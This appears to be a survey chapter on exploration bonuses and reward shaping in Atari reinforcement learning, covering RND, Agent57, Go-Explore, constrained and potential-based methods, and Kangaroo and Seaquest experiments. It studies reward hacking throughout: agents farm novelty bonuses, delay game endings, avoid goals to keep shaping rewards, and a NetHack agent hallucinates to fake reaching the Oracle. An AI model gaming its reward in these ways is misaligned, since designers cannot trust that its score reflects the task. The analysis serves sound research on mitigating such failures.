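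Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the network has to predict. Their method, RND, uses two networks. The target network, f, has random weights that never change. The predictor, f̂, sees the same screen and learns to copy the target's output:

$$i_t = \big\|\hat f(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

The target always gives the same output for the same screen, and the predictor is capable of matching it exactly. The predictor's error therefore comes mostly from having trained on too few similar screens, which is the novelty the bonus is meant to measure.

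RND also counts future points only until the current game ends, but counts future bonuses across games. If bonuses also stopped when the agent died, a difficult jump towards an unknown room could look too risky, since failure would cut off all future novelty. Burda and colleagues kept points within a single game because an agent could otherwise collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and collect it again in the next game.

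The agent learns a separate value for each reward stream and adds the two together, which also allows each stream its own discount factor. Raising the discount factor for points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance in Montezuma's Revenge, but raising the bonus's discount factor as well made performance worse.

The table gives average final scores for RND, for PPO without a bonus, and for an agent with an older kind of bonus based on predicting the next screen.

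| Game | Average human | No bonus | Next-screen prediction | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 |

RND made a large difference in three of the six games. In Montezuma's Revenge, even agents that received no points found more than half of the rooms, because seeking new places led them to use keys and doors. With points included, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

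The RND agent rarely finished the level, for much the same reason that the agent failed in Kangaroo. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys and pass up doors that would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, and the agent succeeded only by accident. They conclude that RND handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that coordinate decisions over a long time.

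### Never Give Up and Agent57

A single bonus weight β has to suit both the start of training, when the agent needs to explore, and the end, when it needs to score. Never Give Up, an agent from DeepMind, avoids this compromise by learning 32 policies at once. Each policy has its own bonus weight β_j and discount factor γ_j, and learns from the reward e_t + β_j i_t. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes that agent and builds on it.

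The bonus in Never Give Up combines two measures of novelty:

$$i_t = i_t^{\text{episode}} \times \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\},\, 5\}$$

The first factor compares the current screen with a memory of the present episode, so it drops quickly if the agent stays in one place. The second, the multiplier α_t, comes from RND and falls slowly over training. Because α_t never drops below 1, the agent still gets a bonus for entering a room in a new game, even if it has seen that room in a thousand earlier ones. This always gives the agent a reason to keep moving, but a policy that follows the bonus never concentrates on scoring. The family of policies therefore includes one with β = 0, which ignores the bonus and pursues only the score.

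In Agent57, β ranges from 0 to 0.3. Policies that mostly pursue points have discount factors up to 0.9999, while the most exploratory has 0.99. A short horizon is enough for bonuses because they arrive often, but points in these games can be far enough apart to require a longer one.

Never Give Up picks a policy uniformly at random for each episode. Agent57 makes this choice with a bandit, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Before each episode, the bandit usually picks a policy that has scored well recently or that it has seldom tried, and sometimes picks one at random. The bandit learns from the full, undiscounted game score. In Gravitar, for example, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues saw it start with exploratory policies and later move to ones with a smaller novelty bonus and longer horizons.

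Agent57 also uses separate networks to learn the values of points and bonuses. In a small test of this change, an agent in an empty room earns 1 point for stepping on a coin, which ends the episode. A policy that seeks points should go straight to the coin, while one that seeks novelty should avoid it and visit every other square. As the bonus increased, Never Give Up's point-seeking policy failed more often to collect the coin, because one network had to represent two very different sets of values. The policy succeeded when each set had its own network.

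Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games. The next table compares it with two agents that have no novelty bonus. R2D2, which Never Give Up extends, is shown here with a bandit that chooses only the discount factor. MuZero plans ahead with a learned model of the game. Skiing scores are negative because they measure lost time.

| Game | Average human | Never Give Up | Agent57 | R2D2 with bandit | MuZero |
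|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 19,094 | 9,352 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | 15,334 | 18,756 | 0 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100,314 | 79,716 | 40,700 | 15,300 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −24,271 | −4,203 | −3,851 | −29,968 |

The first three games show what a bonus can do when points are hard to find. Pitfall is the clearest example, since neither agent without a bonus scored any points. In Skiing, an agent without a bonus got the best score, and Never Give Up did worse than random play, which scores −17,098. Skiing's delayed reward requires a long horizon, and R2D2 came close to the human score with a fixed discount factor of 0.9999. However, the same setting made training very unstable across the full set of games.

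Longer horizons also changed what agents did in James Bond. R2D2 with a standard discount factor learned to clear the game and scored about 30,000. When a bandit chose the discount factor, it picked very high values, and the agent learned to delay the end of the game and scored about 140,000. The earlier calculation for one-time goals predicts this behaviour. Since the bandit selects policies by score, it will choose a loop whenever the loop scores more.

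On Kangaroo, Never Give Up scored 37,393, against 15,186 for a version of R2D2 without the novelty bonus or the bandit. The bonus probably helped the agent get further, but again, we can't confirm that from the score alone.

Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, about 41 years of play at normal speed, to pass the human score in Skiing. In 2022, DeepMind researchers reported an agent called MEME that beat the human benchmark in all 57 games within 390 million frames, 200 times fewer.

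### When the bonus becomes a loop of its own

Agents can get stuck repeating actions that earn the novelty bonus, just as they can with actions that raise the score. Burda and colleagues saw a real case of the noisy-TV problem in Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room couldn't tell whether its next step would take it into the neighbouring room. The agent with the next-screen bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and scored 400 points, far less than PPO with no bonus.

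RND removes that kind of noise, but random scenery can still distract an agent that uses it. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) built a small map with a reward at the top and a corridor at the bottom. They scattered objects along the corridor at random at the start of each episode. RND gave a bonus for each new arrangement, so the corridor kept producing bonuses throughout training. The RND agent did worse than one that learned from the task's reward alone.

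Dangerous situations can also attract an agent that receives a novelty bonus. Once the RND agent had collected the points it knew how to get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often began to jump back and forth over a moving skull, step between laser gates and climb on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments remain novel because they are hard to reach and survive, so the agent has seen few of them. The agent earned no points for this behavior, but it could keep collecting the novelty bonus by repeating it.

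A bonus can also disappear before the agent has finished exploring. Ecoffet and colleagues, who introduced the Go-Explore method in 2019, call this detachment. Suppose an agent explores half of a left-hand corridor, then happens to switch to the right-hand one for many episodes. The explored half of the left corridor is now familiar and gives almost no bonus. The unexplored half may still give a large one, but at γ = 0.99 a bonus of 5 that is 200 steps away is worth only 0.67, so the agent has little reason to go back and finish.

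Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It picks a promising one, returns to it without exploring on the way, and explores from there. The original version returned by restoring a saved game state, which is easy in an emulator but impossible for most robots. It averaged more than 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, over twice Never Give Up's score in the table. Never Give Up reduces the problem by giving bonuses for a familiar corridor again in each new episode.

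*Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) describes an agent that, in each episode, chooses a subgoal it has already discovered, uses an option to return to it, and then switches to a policy that seeks novelty. The choice depends on whether the agent can reach the subgoal, how much task reward it expects, and how much remains to explore nearby. The last factor should make the agent less likely to keep returning to places it has fully explored.

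### Games that did not need a bonus

Where random exploration already finds good rewards, a bonus mainly gives the agent another goal to pursue. Taïga and colleagues found in a 2019 benchmark that bonuses did not consistently beat simple ε-greedy exploration across Atari games. Chen and colleagues found a similar result with RND on 61 games, where they estimated a 49% probability (95% interval 46% to 52%) that an agent with RND would outscore one trained on points alone.

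The average combines large gains and large losses. RND scored much higher than the agent without a bonus in Montezuma's Revenge and much lower in James Bond. Never Give Up was also uneven. It scored −3 in Ice Hockey, where R2D2 scored 87, and played Surround about as badly as a random policy. In videos of Ice Hockey, the exploratory policy of Never Give Up's successor moves around the rink looking for new arrangements and doesn't try to score goals, which shows why a bonus can interfere.

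Tuning the weight for each game takes a lot of computation and doesn't fully solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tried several weights in a selection of games, and none improved RND consistently. Making bonuses and points about equal in size greatly improved performance in James Bond but reduced it in Yars' Revenge. A fixed weight also has to serve the whole of training, though an agent may need to explore at first and later practise what it has found.

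### Rewards from language and vision models

A novelty bonus rewards all new things equally, whether a key or a patch of wall. Language models can help identify which ones matter. In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov and colleagues used a language model to compare pairs of messages from NetHack and choose which described the better event, then trained a second network to produce a reward based on those choices. An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself.

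Combining the reward with a task's own reward led one agent to an unexpected shortcut. Its task was to find a character called the Oracle in NetHack. The agent learned to make itself hallucinate, which changes how monsters look in the game, and collected the task's reward beside a monster that looked like the Oracle. Neither reward produced this behaviour alone. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem misalignment by composition. A designer can test two rewards separately, find no fault in either and still get a loop or a shortcut from their sum.

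Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, can compare what an agent has done with a written instruction. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied a common way to turn this comparison into a reward. The model converts the agent's recent behaviour and the instruction into two vectors, or lists of numbers, and the agent earns more when the vectors point in similar directions. In complex tasks, agents trained this way often did worse than agents given only a novelty bonus.

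Huang and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to false positives, in which the agent earns a reward without following the instruction. The similarity measure responds to shared words and partial matches. It may treat "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" as nearly the same, or reward an agent for picking up a tool when the instruction was to pick it up and then fix a machine. When the researchers reversed a recording, negated its instruction, changed the order of two tasks or left one out, the models still gave high scores.

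In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents favored the easiest rewarded actions, such as moving in a certain direction, and avoided harder ones that needed good timing. The designers had meant the instructions to lead the agents through a multi-step goal, but the agents used them to earn quick rewards.

Missing rewards do less damage than false positives. Huang and colleagues explain this by treating the reward as an estimate of how much the agent can still earn. Suppose the goal is worth 1 point and is 150 steps away, with γ = 0.99. The true value of the agent's state is then about 0.22. If a false positive makes the goal look 50 steps away, the estimate rises to about 0.61, and the agent is drawn to a state that is much less valuable than it seems. If the model fails to reward real progress, the estimate is too low, and the agent loses some guidance but isn't drawn to the wrong state. Their theorem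 shows that overestimates loosen a bound on how far the agent's policy can fall short of the best one, but underestimates don't.

Experiments with artificially corrupted rewards were consistent with this, since false positives lowered final scores more than false negatives did. The researchers' own reward, BIMI, gives a yes or no instead of a graded similarity and reduces the influence of signals that appear too readily. It improved learning in their test environments. The yes-or-no rule gives up some correct rewards to avoid wrong ones, which makes sense if their theory holds.

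### Keeping the task's reward as a constraint

Researchers have proposed several ways to get exploration from a bonus without letting it decide the final behaviour. Chen and colleagues turn the task's reward into a constraint. Let J_E be a policy's expected return in points and J_{E+I} its return in points and bonuses together. The agent should solve

$$\max_{\pi} J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi')$$

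The agent may then use the bonus only to choose among policies that earn the most points. If it met this constraint exactly, the bonus could not reduce the agent's expected points.

Nobody knows the maximum in advance, so the method, EIPO, trains a second policy on points alone and uses its score in place of the maximum. The two policies take turns collecting experience. The policy with the bonus learns from the reward (1 + α)e_t + i_t. If it earns fewer points than the other policy, EIPO raises α so that points count for more. If it earns more, EIPO lowers α, which gives the bonus more influence.

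The approximation means that the guarantee no longer strictly holds, but EIPO still had a 65% chance of outscoring the agent without a bonus, compared with 49% for ordinary RND. It also had a 59% chance of outscoring a version of RND whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule. One reason is that different games need different schedules. In Carnival, α fell near the end of training and the score jumped, so the agent apparently benefited from exploring more at a stage when a fixed schedule would have made it explore less.

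In games where RND already helped, EIPO's average was slightly higher than RND's, but the uncertainty was far too large to tell them apart. Preliminary tests with a different bonus gave less consistent gains. EIPO has a more basic limit with reward loops. Its constraint protects the score, so if punching monkeys earns the most points in Kangaroo, the agent has to punch monkeys.

### Bonuses that cancel out

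Potential-based shaping, in which rewards for progress cancel around a loop, also works for novelty if the potential can depend on the agent's history. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) proves that such a bonus leaves the set of best policies unchanged in episodic tasks. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object that this method cancels all the earlier bonuses at the end of each episode, as if whatever the agent had learned became worthless at that point.

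Lidayan and colleagues instead define a potential φ(h) over everything the agent has experienced during training, h. The bonus is

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

They prove that if φ never decreases during training and has an upper limit, the bonus eventually stops mattering. For any positive ε, however small, there is a point in training after which every policy that maximises points plus bonus comes within ε of the best possible return in points. This is because φ must eventually level off, and then no policy can gain much by raising it further.

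Their simplest test has 100 levers, one of which gives 10 points. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. Each new lever raises it, so the agent tries more of them than it would by random exploration. Once the agent has tried all 100, the potential stays at 100, and with γ = 0.9 every pull gets a penalty of 10 points. Since the penalty is the same for every lever, the agent settles on the one that gives points. An agent that earned a bonus for varying its choices kept switching between the good lever and useless ones.

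In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to roll up one slope to gain enough speed for the other, and it loses a point at each step until it reaches the goal. Lidayan and colleagues compared three added rewards:

- A reward for distance from the bottom of the valley helped the car climb early on, but the agent later learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the reward.
- Ordinary potential-based shaping with the same distance preserved the best policy but did not speed up learning, possibly because the agent lost its bonus each time it rolled back.
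- A potential equal to the greatest distance so far, smoothed over time, helped the agent reach the goal sooner and caused no loop.

They also describe how to rewrite the prediction-error bonus as two parts. The first is an ordinary shaping reward for reaching states that a fixed model predicts poorly. The second rewards the best accuracy the learning model has achieved so far on a fixed set of examples. The first part gives nothing for staying in place, and watching static can't raise that accuracy forever, so the agent has no lasting reason to keep watching the television.

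The theorem establishes which policy will be best late in training, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it. Ordinary shaping in Mountain Car also had a guarantee, and it didn't help. As with other potential-based shaping, if looping earns the most points, it remains the best policy under this method.

### Exploring through a separate policy

A designer can also keep the two rewards separate instead of adjusting their sum. In *Deep Learning of Intrinsically Motivated Options in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Bagot, Mets and colleagues (2022) train one policy, the exploiter, on points alone and one or more explorers on bonuses alone. The exploiter can call an explorer as an option that controls the agent for 50 steps. All the policies learn from the same stored experience, so the exploiter can learn from a reward that an explorer found.

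Adding an explorer, like adding any other option, doesn't change which outcomes the exploiter prefers. If an explorer wastes time, calling it has low value, so the exploiter stops calling it. To test this, Bagot and colleagues added an explorer whose reward was random noise. Performance did not suffer in the games they tried, and they report that adding the same noise to a weighted sum of rewards would need heavy tuning to avoid harm. The evidence is experimental, and the paper offers no formal guarantee.

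The separation has a drawback. The method did about as well as ordinary bonuses in most games, but it scored lower than a weighted sum with RND in Montezuma's Revenge and lower than the agent without a bonus in Gravitar. In Pitfall, both explorers led the exploiter into hazards that lost it points, so it learned to stand still and score 0. Bagot and colleagues count this as a success because the exploiter ignored harmful behaviour. But Never Give Up and Agent57 scored more than 15,000 in Pitfall, so points were available to an agent that kept exploring through the early losses. A policy that calls explorers only when they seem worthwhile can give up on exploration for the same reason it gives up on an unrewarded climb.

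Separate exploring and exploiting policies can also differ so much that one learns little from the other's experience. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) measured this difference on two small tasks and found that it was larger when the exploring policy learned from bonuses alone than when it also received points. In *LESSON* (2023), a learned controller chooses among several exploration strategies, including random actions and a policy that follows prediction errors. The controller receives both points and bonuses for its choices, so it may choose random actions where the prediction-error policy earns too few points.

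*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) builds the protection against loops into the options' own rewards. Its agent learns several functions, u_i, that describe how the states of a game connect to one another. Each function gives two options, one that tries to raise it and one that tries to lower it. The reward for raising it over n steps is

$$u_i(x_{t+n}) - u_i(x_t)$$

The intermediate values cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping without a discount. An option therefore earns nothing in total if it circles back to the same screen, but can earn a lot if it travels far in a consistent direction. A separate network learns which options lead to points, so these rewards give the agent new ways to travel without changing the score it is trying to maximise.

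## Tests in Kangaroo, Seaquest and Donkey Kong

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt have run a series of experiments on these games, and several of the experiments measure progress separately from the score. They began in 2024 by rewarding an agent for following the route to the joey in Kangaroo.

### Paying the kangaroo to follow the route

Delfosse and colleagues built agents called SCoBots, which choose actions based on a list of the objects on the screen and the distances between them. The final policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. A designer can guide the training by adding rewards. In Kangaroo, the guided agent earned 1 extra point for each pixel it moved in the right direction along its floor and a fifth of a point for each pixel it climbed. It lost the same amounts for moving back.

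Because these payments cancel when the kangaroo walks back and forth, the agent can't exploit them as the cycling agent did. But they leave out the discount factor that potential-based shaping requires. If Φ is the kangaroo's progress along the route, we can split each payment into two parts:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping and doesn't change the best policy. The rest is a steady reward for being far along the route. At γ = 0.99, it comes to 3 points per step once the kangaroo has made 300 points of progress. The guided agent therefore had a reason to climb even if the game's own points favoured punching. The reward code also subtracted nothing when the kangaroo lost a life, so the agent could earn the rewards for the same stretch again.

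After 20 million frames of training, the guided agents completed the level every time and scored 4,050 points. SCoBots without guidance scored 2,777 and PPO scored 790, and neither completed the level. These scores don't support the paper's claim that punching earns more than climbing to the joey. The same researchers got 13,297 points from PPO, more than three times the guided agents' score, but with clipped rewards and in an older version of the game that doesn't repeat actions at random. Those settings differ too much for a fair comparison between punching and climbing.

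The guided agents also had an easier task. Delfosse and colleagues showed them only the two nearest objects and removed several joystick combinations, including punching while moving. Some of the improvement may come from these changes rather than from the added reward.

### Taking the monkeys away

An agent that understands that it has to rescue the joey in Kangaroo should find this easier without monkeys. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* using HackAtari, a tool that changes a game by overwriting values in the console's memory as it runs. They removed the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo, so the player can walk to the joey unharmed, and the sharks and enemy submarines from Seaquest.

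The agents had trained only on the original games. People practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15. At least eight people played each game. The researchers asked them to maximise their score and paid a bonus for doing well.

The table gives average scores that exclude the best and worst quarters of the episodes. C51 is a variant of DQN that learns the distribution of possible returns, and IMPALA trains on many copies of a game at once.

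| Player | Kangaroo | Kangaroo without dangers | Seaquest | Seaquest without enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9,669 | 19 | 5,916 | 268 |
| C51 | 7,456 | 6 | 123,623 | 0 |
| PPO | 13,525 | 0 | 1,836 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 6,244 | 0 | 951 | 0 |
| People | 460 | 2,431 | 2,626 | 12,192 |

People scored about five times as high in both games once the dangers were gone, so there were still plenty of points to earn, but the agents scored almost nothing. In Kangaroo, we would expect this from agents that had learned to do little except punch monkeys.

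But a score of zero doesn't prove that an agent ignored the long task in the original game. C51 scored 123,623 points in ordinary Seaquest. A shark is worth only 20 points until the player starts surfacing with full loads of divers, so an agent that never did this would have to shoot more than 6,000 sharks to reach that score. C51 had almost certainly learned to deliver divers, yet it scored nothing in the version without enemies. Its behaviour may have depended on seeing enemies, which were present throughout its training.

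The test therefore shows how fragile a policy is more clearly than what the agent was pursuing. Giving agents the positions of objects didn't solve the problem either. All six object-based agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested in the danger-free version of Kangaroo scored zero. One of them, a SCoBot, had also scored zero in the original game, so its result can't show a failure to adapt.

### Training with rules and then removing them

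Ye and colleagues used hand-written rules to get an agent started, then let it learn without them. Their method is called H²RL, short for Hybrid Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning. It has three stages:

1. PPO trains each option separately, with its own reward and in a modified game. In Kangaroo, the climbing option earns 20 points for reaching certain positions. The modified game has no coconuts and returns the kangaroo to her last floor when she loses a life.
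2. A logic-based controller chooses among the finished options while a neural network learns to play alongside it from the screen. A gate decides how much influence each has.
3. The researchers remove the controller, the options and the gate. The network continues training on its own with ordinary PPO.

During the second stage, the probability of an action a is

$$\pi(a) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{options}}(a) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{network}}(a)$$

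where β is the weight that the gate gives to the options. If β is 0.8, the options choose "up" with probability 90% and the network chooses it with probability 10%, the agent goes up 74% of the time. It therefore experiences the results of climbing long before the network would have climbed by itself. When going up works out well, PPO also raises the network's own probability of choosing it.

In Kangaroo, the rules favour the network when something is nearby and plenty of time remains, and the options otherwise. The options can therefore take the kangaroo along the route while the network learns to deal with monkeys and coconuts.

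DQN and C51 can learn from another agent's experience, so their pretraining was simpler. The logic-based controller played the game, and the two agents trained on its stored experience.

### Which agents climbed in Kangaroo

Ye and colleagues ran each agent 30 times and measured how often it reached the upper floors. Without pretraining, PPO, DQN and C51 never reached the second floor. The hybrid agent in the table is H²PPO, which uses the network and options together to play.

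| Agent | Score | Runs that reached floor 3 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 14,592 | 0% |
| PPO with object positions added | 14,247 | 0% |
| Neural high-level controller | 10,601 | 0% |
| Logic-based controller and options only | 2,238 | 30% |
| Hybrid agent (H²PPO) | 5,351 | 60% |
| C51 after pretraining | 8,193 | 100% |
| DQN after pretraining | 114,665 | 100% |
| Network after further PPO training | 131,842 | not reported |

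The neural high-level controller learned from the score and settled on attacking enemies in a corner, as expected from the earlier example of punching and climbing options. Neither hierarchy nor information about the objects was enough to prevent this.

An agent that climbs only moderately well can score less than one that stays at the bottom. The hybrid agent reached the top floor in half its runs and scored about a third as much as PPO. Even the pretrained C51, which reached the top every time, scored less than ordinary C51's 13,854 points. These results alone would make punching look like the better policy.

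If the further-trained network still climbs, it changes that conclusion. The paper doesn't report which floors it reached, but its score suggests that it does climb. The pretrained DQN had a similar score and reached the top floor in every run. The agents known to stay on the bottom floor all scored between about 13,900 and 14,800, so punching probably can't earn much more than that before time runs out. The clipped and Pop-Art agents discussed earlier scored about 13,000, so they may also have stayed on the bottom floor punching.

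An agent could still get into another loop higher up. Kangaroo has a bell that brings back the fruit, so an agent could in principle keep ringing it and collecting the fruit instead of rescuing the joey. A count of completed levels would show whether this happens.

### Applying the three tests to Kangaroo

The intended behaviour seems to earn a much higher total score. The further-trained network earned nine times as many points as PPO, so the loop was not the best policy under the game's reward.

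This result depends on the first level restarting after the rescue, which lets the agent repeat a climb it already knows, presumably with a new time limit each time. If the episode ended with the rescue, the agent would not earn those later points. In the ordinary game, it would have to learn new levels to keep scoring.

It is harder to tell which behaviour earns more under the training objective. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99, and the paper doesn't state whether training clipped the rewards. Its experiments use the software library CleanRL, whose standard Atari programs do clip them. If training clipped the rewards, a large reward for the rescue may have counted for no more than the reward for a punch.

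Even without clipping, discounting could favour the loop. Suppose both agents played for equally long, so that climbing earned nine times as many points per step, and all these points arrived at the rescue. Under the formulas for loops and repeatable goals, the climb then has a higher value than the loop only if it takes less than about 350 decisions, or 23 seconds. This limit would be lower if the climbing agent scored more partly because it played for longer, and higher if it collected some of its points on the way up.

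The clearest evidence comes from starting with the intended behaviour. After pretraining, the network scored only 2,754 when it played alone. Ordinary PPO training then raised its score to 131,842, with the same discount factor that had left PPO on the bottom floor. If the training objective strongly favoured punching, we would expect the network to drift back to punching and score about 14,000. Instead, it apparently kept climbing to higher floors and got much better at it.

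The pretrained DQN supports the same conclusion. It learned from the experience of a controller that scored about 2,200 and reached the top in 30% of runs, yet its own score was about fifty times higher. As in the robot mazes where a flat agent learned from a hierarchical one, the experience seems to have been the useful contribution. The comparison is incomplete, though, because the stored experience probably contained few long stretches of punching, so DQN may have had little chance to learn how much reward the loop gave.

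In this version of Kangaroo, then, the most likely fault is a failure to find the better policy, but a difference in training length could also explain the result. Ye and colleagues list a training length of 40 million steps for both their models and their options, so the further-trained network probably had at least twice as much training as PPO, not counting the training of its options. They don't report a PPO agent trained for the same total.

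The method also worked in a version of Kangaroo with continuous joystick movements, where the hybrid agent scored 84,665 and PPO scored 1,785. The neural controller averaged 19,854, with a standard deviation almost as large. Some of the neural controller's runs may have found a much better policy than others, but the paper gives no floor counts for this version.

### Donkey Kong and Seaquest

The gains in Donkey Kong were even larger. PPO scored 4,536, less than one full bonus for reaching the top. The hybrid agent scored 33,657, and the further-trained network averaged 216,793 with a standard deviation of 125,655. The logic-based controller scored 905 without the network, and the neural controller scored 418.

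These scores show that PPO missed a much better policy, but they don't show what that policy was. The paper reports no measure of progress in Donkey Kong. Mario can earn 800 points each time he smashes a barrel with the hammer, and one of the hand-made options rewards this, so a high score could come from reaching the princess repeatedly, from smashing barrels or from both.

Seaquest gave much weaker results. Pretraining lowered the score of all three algorithms:

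| Algorithm | Without pretraining | After pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,247 | 1,802 |
| DQN | 3,259 | 1,966 |
| C51 | 4,381 | 2,774 |

Further training raised the PPO network's score to 4,759, which is 47% higher than ordinary PPO's, but the network had trained for longer. The paper doesn't report how many divers any of these agents rescued.

Ye and colleagues suggest that their rules or options for Seaquest may have been poor, and the rules do have a gap. The submarine may go up for air only if it has a diver aboard, but the rule for fetching a diver applies only when oxygen is high. If oxygen runs low before the submarine has picked up a diver, no rule produces the action it needs, yet the gate favours the rules in this situation.

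An agent may not need such rules in Seaquest. The C51 agent in the HackAtari experiments reached 123,623 points without them, about 26 times the score of the further-trained network. The two experiments used different training settings, so comparing these scores isn't a fair test of the methods, but an ordinary agent can score far higher than any agent in the H²RL experiments did.

Some of the other comparison agents were also very weak. An option-critic agent scored 38 in Seaquest, below the 70 points that random play earned in the HackAtari tests. The researchers had to write their own version of h-DQN, and because it was unstable during evaluation, they reported its best scores from training, which were 112 in Seaquest, 322 in Kangaroo and 434 in Donkey Kong. These scores are poor evidence of what option-critic or h-DQN can do.

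### Skills with rewards drafted by a language model

H²RL needs experts to design each option. For NEXUS, the agent described earlier that trains each skill on its own reward, Emunds and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to do part of this work. They gave it the game's manual and a list of the objects the agent could observe. GPT-4o proposed three or four skills, wrote a reward function for each, and then wrote rules for choosing among them.

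The drafts contained faults that could have created new loops. GPT-4o's climbing reward for Kangaroo gave 0.1 points for every step upward and subtracted nothing for going down, so the kangaroo could have collected points forever by moving up and down a ladder. In the final version, the reward follows the change in height and is zero when the kangaroo crashes. The draft combat reward for Seaquest was given whenever the number of enemies fell, which would also happen when a shark swam off the screen. The researchers tied this reward to the score instead. They also set distance limits, changed the priority of some rules and dropped or merged skills.

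Emunds and colleagues compared the three high-level controllers described earlier: a neural network, fixed rules, and a mix in which a network chooses among the skills that the rules permit. They trained six copies of each for 200 million frames in JAXAtari, a rebuilt version of the Atari games. They also compared them with other agents, including PQN, a variant of DQN that learns from many games in parallel, and BlendRL, which combines a neural network with detailed hand-written rules for individual actions.

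| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers collected | Kangaroo score | Level progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 550 | 33.3% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 950 | 47.3% |
| NEXUS, neural controller | 2,101 | 9.2 | 1,889 | 70.6% |
| NEXUS, fixed rules | 2,229 | 12.4 | 1,030 | 83.8% |
| NEXUS, mixed controller | 2,186 | 10.8 | 909 | 85.6% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 1,956 | 101.7% |

Progress above 100% apparently means that an agent went on past the first level.

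In Seaquest, the agents that collected more divers generally scored more. In Kangaroo, the mixed controller got almost twice as far as PQN without earning any more points. The neural controller had a higher average score than the other two controllers, but its standard deviation was 1,771, so its lead is uncertain.

None of these agents came close to the 14,000 points that PPO earned from punching in the H²RL experiments, and PPO itself scored only 550 here. The rebuilt game and the object-based inputs may explain some of the difference. But PPO's low score means that NEXUS was never compared with an agent that had learned to collect points by punching repeatedly. The results are therefore better evidence that NEXUS can make progress up the floors than that it can give up a rewarding alternative.

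### Whether the skills survive a simpler game

Emunds and colleagues also removed the enemies and other threats, as in the HackAtari tests, without retraining the agents.

| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers collected | Kangaroo score | Level progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 4.7 | 150 | 33.3% |
| PQN | 0 | 4.0 | 339 | 40.5% |
| NEXUS, neural controller | 0 | 6.7 | 551 | 58.9% |
| NEXUS, fixed rules | 9,417 | 41.0 | 449 | 52.0% |
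| NEXUS, mixed controller | 2,483 | 15.3 | 675 | 72.1% |
| BlendRL | 24,756 | 55.6 | 1,944 | 118.3% |

Fixed rules helped greatly in Seaquest. They still sent the submarine to the surface at the right times, and it no longer had any enemies to fight. PPO, PQN and the neural version of NEXUS picked up divers but scored nothing, presumably because they failed to deliver full loads. An agent can therefore carry out part of the intended behaviour and still score zero, which is another reason for caution about the zeros in the HackAtari results.

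In Kangaroo, the fixed-rule agent's progress fell more than any other agent's, from 83.8% to 52.0%. The rules can select the climbing skill correctly, but the neural network that carries it out had only trained with monkeys present. The mixed controller's progress also fell, but by less.

Object-detection errors also had different effects across games. When the researchers hid 10% of detections and slightly shifted object positions during testing, all the agents did much worse in Seaquest but better in Kangaroo. The researchers suspect that noise encourages exploration, at least when it is also present during training.

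### Did the agents have the wrong goal?

Ye and colleagues call the PPO and DQN policies in Kangaroo "misaligned" despite their high scores, because the agents never climb. In the HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues use the same word for agents that rely on shortcuts and fail when the game becomes easier. That failure is different from neglecting a multi-step goal, since the C51 agent in Seaquest failed the simplified game but had probably learned to rescue divers in the original.

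In Kangaroo, PPO arguably did what it was trained to do. The researchers trained it on the score, and it had no way of knowing that the manual makes rescuing the joey the goal. In the HackAtari tests, it scored 13,525, while people who were also asked to maximise their score averaged 460.

The score of 131,842 weakens this defence. In the version of the game that restarts the first level, PPO earned only about 11% as many points as the further-trained network, so it failed at the benchmark's task as well as at the rescue. "Misaligned" suggests that the agent successfully pursued the wrong goal, but PPO seems to have pursued the score and got stuck. Designers might therefore be able to solve the problem with better exploration, without changing the reward.

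The word fits the NEXUS results for Kangaroo somewhat better, since the mixed controller climbed much further than PQN but scored about the same. If even a skilled climber earned no more than an agent that stayed low, an agent trained on score would have no incentive to attempt the rescue, and the designer would have to reward the rescue separately.

### How much human knowledge explains

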